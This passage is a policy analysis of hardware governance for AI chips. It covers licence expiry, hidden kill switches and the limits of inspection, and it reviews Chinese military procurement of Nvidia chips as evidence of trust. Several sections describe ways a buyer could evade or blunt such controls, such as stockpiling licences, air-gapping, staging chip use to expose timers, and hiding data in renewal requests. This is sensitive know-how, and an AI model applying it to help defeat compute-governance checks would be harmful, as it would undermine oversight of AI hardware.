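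The ministry is also fairly safe from new firmware rules and withheld updates. It can keep the firmware version it has tested, because outsiders have fewer ways to exploit old flaws in an isolated system. It should buy its spare chips at the start, since replacements bought years later might have new restrictions in their firmware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chips made before any governance requirement would remain in use for a long time. A military buyer therefore has reason to keep older chips even after faster ones are available.

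An expiring licence is a much bigger problem. In Petrie's 2024 design, the ministry could send the regulator a list of its chips' identity numbers, even by email, and bring the licences back on a storage device. It could also ask for many licences at once, and thirteen of the week-long ones in his example would keep a chip running for about three months. But Petrie regards stockpiling as a way to evade control, and suggests that regulators could demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

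Petrie's 2025 design would be harder for an isolated site to use. Each renewal requires a chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, or 10 megabytes for the whole cluster. A security officer could not tell whether the numbers were random or contained encrypted secrets, and 10 kilobytes can hold about 300 encryption keys. Petrie mentions this concern. His examples assume that the chips renew their licences once or twice a day, so someone would have to carry data across the air gap that often. The issuer could make each licence last longer, but the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a power cut, the cluster would be useless until a courier had taken out new requests and returned with new licences.

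A licence rule would therefore make isolation harder to maintain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that hardware governance can accommodate offline chips through periodic reauthorisation and inspections. This is true for the regulator, but the ministry would have to reveal how many chips it had and perhaps what they were for, or let inspectors in. Each renewal would also cause more disruption at more isolated sites.

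Isolation does not stop a hidden timer. The ministry could run a few chips from the same batch continuously, well before putting the rest into service, so that a trigger based on hours of use would go off in the test machines first. Setting the date forward on some of the test machines would expose a trigger that relied on the server's calendar, but not one with its own counter. Starting different groups of chips at different times would make it less likely that they all failed together. None of these measures would stop a trigger set off by a pattern in the data.

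The best protection against all of these routes is a fallback that does not depend on the same supplier, such as a smaller cluster of domestic chips or a way for people to do the most urgent work without AI.

### Why inspection cannot rule out a hidden function

An inspector can find a suspicious function but cannot test every condition that might activate one. If the trigger is a particular 128-bit number, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take around 10²² years.

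Taking chips apart has limits too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest examining a random sample in detail. If inspectors sample a fraction *p* of all chips and *n* chips are bad, the chance of picking at least one bad chip is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inspectors sampled one chip in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 bad chips, but less than a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. They would also have to recognise a bad chip when they saw it. They can compare it with the maker's design files, if the maker provides them, but a function the maker put in the design would match those files. Aarne and Petrie warn that a subtle weakness from the design stage can be hard to spot afterwards, even when the design is public.

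### Designs meant to reassure buyers

Researchers who want hardware controls have tried to answer these fears. Petrie and colleagues want their guarantee processor to be fully open source so that outside engineers could check it for secret commands. It might start from an existing project such as OpenTitan, a public design for a security chip. But the AI chip beside it would probably still contain proprietary circuits and firmware, and a buyer would need to know that the factory had followed the published design. To check this, Aarne and Petrie would put representatives of rival blocs in the factories, which would require unusual cooperation between countries that suspect each other of sabotage.

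They also suggest giving each device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A hidden function in one processor could not then secretly approve something that the other had refused. In their example, security measures grow from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, which a military buyer could probably afford. But the arrangement makes a shutdown easier, because either bloc could build its processor to produce a mismatched output in a crisis and so lock the device.

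Other designs limit what outsiders can command. In Petrie and colleagues' version, the circuit that destroys a chip's secrets after tampering is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can set it off remotely. They also propose a "baseline ruleset" that gives chip owners permanent rights. Small clusters, or particular programs that the authorities had approved as safe, could keep running even after a licence expired. This could help a military buyer a great deal if its most important systems needed only modest computing power. The objection is that, because these rights are permanent, the authorities could not reliably force owners to install a correction if someone found a way to link many small clusters together.

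Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, is a more familiar example. CNAS (2024) praises it as a reliable mechanism that puts the customer's security and privacy first. It ensures that a device runs only legitimate firmware, which helps deter thieves. But Apple decides which firmware is legitimate, so the module does little for a customer worried about Apple or the US government.

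Several states could also share control of the licences. The buyer is much safer if one state's signature is enough, because the chip then stops only if they all refuse. If every state has to sign, any one of them can stop it. Aarne and Petrie discuss the one-signature arrangement as a protection against abuse. A ministry would be safest if its own government were in the group, since it could always get a licence at home. But then the system could not restrain that government, and Washington would be very unlikely to let Beijing license chips smuggled into China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates remote disablement as politically speculative because many states would reject a single authority with such power, and notes that nobody has designed a shared alternative in detail.

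A supplier could instead exempt armed forces from the licence rule, either by selling them chips without the function or by permanently disconnecting it before delivery. This may be the most practical option for a close ally, much as Israel obtained unusual independence with its F-35s. But exempt chips would be especially valuable to smugglers, and a separate model for armed forces would reveal which shipments were military. The buyer would also have to trust that the supplier had removed or disconnected the function, because inspection could not fully confirm it.

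An exemption that depended on what the chip was doing would be even less reliable. Aarne and Petrie consider the reverse case, a chip that locks itself when someone uses it for a military purpose such as flying an armed drone. They doubt the chip could detect that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying packages or bombs. A chip meant to keep working only for military users would have the same difficulty. In practice, the supplier would have to decide which customers to exempt, and it would be least likely to exempt the PLA.

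## What Chinese military purchases show about trust

If China's armed forces believed that American AI chips contained a hidden kill switch, they would presumably stop buying them, or at least keep them away from important work. Procurement records offer a rough way to check. PLA units and defence universities publish many of their equipment requests so that companies can bid, and American researchers have collected thousands. Most date from before the CAC's accusation in July 2025, so they show how far military buyers trusted American chips in general. Far fewer show how buyers behaved afterwards.

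### Requests before the accusation

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises the most detailed study of these chip requests. The company, which sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a particular chip model, and WireScreen traced 374 firms behind the transactions. The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA.

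Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, more than any other model, although the United States banned its export to China in October 2022. Another 70 list the A800, a version Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Nvidia could legally sell it there for about a year. The two models account for nearly half of the requests for specific chips, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. The newer H100 appears in 58 records and its Chinese version, the H800, in 17.

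The A800 is the most informative of these. Like the H20, it was made only for China, so Yuyuan Tantian's later argument about kill switches applies to it too, yet military buyers readily asked for it while it was legal.

The records show what buyers wanted and which suppliers agreed to provide it, but not what arrived. WireScreen analyst John Costello told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military (*Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, 2026), but requests and contract awards alone do not prove this. Delivery matters less for the question of trust, because a unit that asks for an A100 by name is evidently willing to use one. Supply problems prevented the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the PLA's Cyberspace Force, from completing some of its purchases after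 the export controls, and it advertised them again in another form.

In January 2025, even the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, announced that it intended to buy a server with eight Nvidia H100s. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) notes that the department asked for "genuine licensed products". This condition suggests the department was more worried about counterfeits than about what Nvidia might have put in genuine chips.

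Some requests state a purpose. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Other buyers work on war games or simulate nuclear explosions. A sudden shutdown would inconvenience these users, but they could usually rerun the job on another machine.

Public requests probably over-represent small, experimental projects. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found none for a major weapons system. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers had no access to classified purchases, which probably include the computers for missiles and command posts. The original notices are also no longer online,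 so outsiders cannot easily check the sample.

### The nuclear weapons laboratory

The China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, has been on a US export blacklist since 1997 and has more reason than almost any other Chinese buyer to fear American sabotage. Yet Lin and Strumpf (2023) found that the laboratory had bought chips from American companies, including Intel and Nvidia, at least a dozen times since 2020 (*China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*). Official documents show that small Chinese companies fulfilled most of the orders, which makes this stronger evidence than a list of requests.

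Many of the chips went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes the modelling of nuclear explosions. Lin and Strumpf also found at least 34 of the academy's research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Experts thought at least seven of the papers described work that could help maintain a nuclear stockpile. Six of those were about inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers produce small fusion reactions like those in a thermonuclear weapon.

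Most of the hardware was ordinary. Nvidia said the academy's researchers had used general-purpose graphics chips of the kind found in personal computers. One tender, from November 2020, was for computing systems with 49 Nvidia chips, only four of which were V100s, a high-end data-centre model. Anyone in China could buy some of the same models on Taobao, a shopping site.

Buying common parts from a reseller helps protect a weapons laboratory from targeted tampering, because neither Nvidia nor the US government would know which cards it was going to receive. This would not help against a function built into every card, but such a function would also endanger millions of other customers. The laboratory could further reduce the risk by keeping its computers offline and repeating important calculations on different hardware. Its purchases therefore show that it would accept American chips for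 research, but they are little evidence of whether China's military would trust those chips for nuclear command.

The purchases also came at least two and a half years before the CAC's accusation. WireScreen's study adds later evidence on nuclear simulation, but the published summaries do not date the requests involved.

### Purchases after the summons

The most useful period for testing the accusation begins in the summer of 2025. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, reviewed Chinese contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. According to its paper *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips in that time, for about $1.7 million. The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July, so some of these contracts may be slightly too early to test the accusation.

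None of the buyers that C4ADS names is a PLA unit. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which bought four A100s for a communications management platform. The academy belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so it probably had a good chance to hear about the regulator's concerns.

Demand continued into 2026. For *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from that year. The main buyer in his report is Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of elite universities with close ties to the arms industry. In *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products*, Radio Free Asia (2026)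 found another purchase by a blacklisted institution.

| Buyer | Date | Chips | Stated use or user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | July 2025 to January 2026 | Four A100s | Communications management platform | C4ADS |
| Shanghai Maritime University | July 2025 to January 2026 | Two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards; tender only | Remote control of a container terminal | C4ADS |
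| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | January 2026 | Two seven-month rentals of servers with eight H200s each | Fine-tuning and training AI models | Baptista |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute | April 2026 | Rented access to at least 24 A100s | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulations | Baptista |
| National Supercomputing Center in Jinan | June 2026 | One batch of RTX 5090 cards and DGX Spark desktop computers | Workstations for an "edge intelligent computing" team | Radio Free Asia |
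| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | October 2026 | Two H200s | Not given | Baptista |

Other leading universities were buying too. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) examined 54 procurement records from Tsinghua University, which has ties to the defence sector, and found that it awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s between November 2025 and May 2026. In March 2026, DW's *北航、哈工大等近期入手搭载敏感、高端AI芯片的超微服务器* (2026) reported that Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, two more of the Seven Sons, had recently obtained Super Micro servers with A100s.

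These awards are somewhat better evidence of real purchases than requests. Baptista notes that Chinese public buyers must verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. But a contract does not prove that the chips arrived or that the supplier described them correctly.

The rentals are the purchases least consistent with a fear of remote shutdown, because a tenant cannot air-gap the machine, choose its firmware or inspect it. The suppliers' records also did not list the rented servers' locations. Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school, whose staff presumably understand these risks, signed two rental contracts less than six months after the CAC's warning. PLA bodies had used similar arrangements. The Joint Logistics Support Force, which supplies the other branches, awarded a commercial computing company, Paratera, a framework contract worth 20 million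 yuan for GPU time.

A defence university's purchases are imperfect evidence about the armed forces, because the buyer's name is often not enough to tell how the chips will be used. Two H200s for a management school probably have nothing to do with weapons. A Beihang graduate told The Wire China that military work was a small part of what his university did, and compared it to defence-funded research at American universities. But Northwestern Polytechnical has also sought servers with chips matching Nvidia's specifications to process data from drones.

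There is much less evidence about the PLA's own units after the summons. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a July 2025 request for a server with H20s, the chip that the CAC named at the end of that month. The buyer wanted it to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which could mean weapons modelling or something more routine. Two months earlier, a PLA laboratory had asked for sixteen H100s to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors.

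The H20 request is McFaul and Bresnick's latest dated example. Their collection contains hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they do not say how many came after the summons. PLA units may have stopped asking for Nvidia chips, or they may have moved the requests out of public view. Bresnick later noted that the nominee to lead the US National Security Agency had told Congress the PLA was "aggressively" seeking American chips. The nominee may have had secret evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

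### Orders for domestic hardware

The same sources contain signs that the PLA is moving away from American chips. McFaul and Bresnick report that many of the PLA documents they reviewed require domestic technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, analysed several hundred tenders and told Reuters in October 2025 that the military had made more use that year of contractors who claimed to sell only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm the trend independently, but its own review also found military demand for Huawei's chips.

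*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes one of the contractors, Shanxi 100 Trust, which advertises "domestically produced core components" and builds its computers mainly around Huawei processors and AI chips. The company's defence contracts appear to be worth tens of millions of yuan, far more than the 11.9 million yuan that C4ADS counted for all 56 restricted chips. On these figures, the PLA already buys a substantial amount of Chinese hardware.

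A computer labeled "domestic" can still contain foreign chips. WireScreen found that military units often tried to put Nvidia chips into approved servers from Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur. A Chinese server would not protect a unit from a kill switch in the chip, so the practice makes more sense as a way to satisfy a purchasing rule.

A preference for domestic chips may have nothing to do with backdoors. The PLA could want them because Washington might cut off supplies, because regulations encourage Chinese products, or because Huawei's chips have improved. The published findings from WireScreen, CSET and C4ADS include no tender that excludes Nvidia over a suspected backdoor.

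Chinese military writing is similarly indirect. Cheung and Lau found PLA researchers praising DeepSeek's AI models because they could run on Huawei's Ascend chips and so reduce dependence on Western suppliers. Some analysts they cite worried about exposed code and manipulation of the open-source AI models, not about the chips. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree", which suggests he wanted more access to the technology.

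The PLA takes backdoors seriously as a general problem. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for AI tools to detect them, but do not specify whether the tools were meant for foreign processors. 經濟通, a Hong Kong news agency, relayed a report by the state broadcaster CCTV in which the cybersecurity expert Yan Huaizhi warned that the United States could use chip backdoors to cut off power, paralyse communications or even control military equipment. Yan compared a backdoor to a secret extra key for a smart door lock, but gave no evidence from a chip.

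### Nvidia's claim that the PLA does not need its chips

Nvidia says the Chinese military has little use for its products. Jensen Huang has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". In June 2026 he told The New York Times that it made no more sense for China's military to depend on American technology than for the American military to use Chinese technology.

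The military requests support Rizzo's point about scale. He pointed out that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and the military requested far fewer. WireScreen found more than 500 requests for Nvidia chips, according to The New York Times. At an average of two chips per request, that would be about 1,000 chips over six years if suppliers had delivered them all. The true average may be several times higher, but the PLA would still have too few chips to train a leading AI model. It can instead use models that Chinese companies have trained, often on American chips, as McFaul and Bresnick point out.

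China probably makes enough AI chips for its armed forces. The New York Times cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei would make millions of chips in 2026. Even if most of them are less capable than Nvidia's, the government could reserve a few thousand for the PLA.

But an adequate supply of domestic chips doesn't mean military researchers prefer them, and they have kept using Nvidia's. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which academics at the National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons referred to A100s. The same institutions filed 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. In June 2025, the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering applied for a patent on a system for finding targets in remote-sensing images, which it said it had trained on A100s. Some of these chips may have been in Chinese laboratories since before the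 export ban, so the applications are better evidence of continued use than of new purchases.

Nvidia's description of the PLA's holdings as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" also looks too low. Two requests alone total 24 H100s, sixteen in one and eight in the other, although neither record proves delivery. Rizzo told Reuters that military use of restricted chips would be a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance. That may be true of a weapon that has to work for decades, but a laboratory can run a GPU for years with the software it already has, and Chinese resellers can replace broken parts.

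Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it wants Washington to let it sell more chips to China. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Reber's statement that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches. If Reber is right, the PLA's security concerns have no basis in the hardware, and a well-informed military might decide to rely on the chips. Huang can reply that the PLA cannot verify the denial, and that Washington could cut off its supply anyway. Both are good reasons for the PLA to keep American chips out of weapons, but neither prevents a researcher from ordering the chips.

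### Why the military might buy chips that Beijing distrusts

The records are best explained by military buyers using American chips for work where a failure would be tolerable, such as simulation, password cracking and training small AI models. An organisation could fear a wartime shutdown and still do this work on Nvidia chips, as long as it kept them out of its missiles and command networks. But the more sensitive purchases are secret, so the records would look much the same if the PLA used Nvidia chips everywhere. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task, so their study cannot show whether demands for domestic hardware are more common in command systems than in research.

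Researchers want Nvidia chips partly because the chips perform well and are familiar. The researchers' programs already run on CUDA, and moving them to Huawei's software takes time. After the export controls, some military buyers lowered their technical requirements and used new intermediaries, including shell companies. Costello estimated that the military took about a year to adapt. Buyers who go to this much trouble must see a real advantage in the American chips, or at least a real difficulty in switching.

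Some buyers may ignore Beijing's warnings. The head of a laboratory needs results this year and would bear little of the blame if Washington disabled thousands of chips in a war. Nvidia chips in "domestic" servers suggest that units sometimes technically comply with a rule while defeating its purpose. This explanation is weaker for the period before the summons, when the Central Military Commission's own logistics department was requesting H100s.

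A few buyers may have wanted the chips because they distrusted them. The New York Times raised the possibility that some military organisations were taking Nvidia chips apart to find weaknesses or copy the technology. This could explain an order for one or two chips, but not rented servers or requests that specify an ordinary computing job.

It is also possible that the accusation was mainly rhetoric. For six years, PLA units named Nvidia products in public notices on official platforms, and their commanders could have stopped them. This is good evidence that military leaders did not consider the chips too dangerous for general use before July 2025. It does not show that the CAC was insincere, because American proposals that year may have raised a new concern. The August guidance against using H20s for national security work also suggests some sincerity.

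If PLA units sharply reduced their requests for Nvidia chips after the summer of 2025, in the kinds of research where they used to ask for them, that would suggest the military took the warning seriously. McFaul and Bresnick have promised a fuller study of the PLA's requests for computing power, and their records run late enough to check for such a drop.
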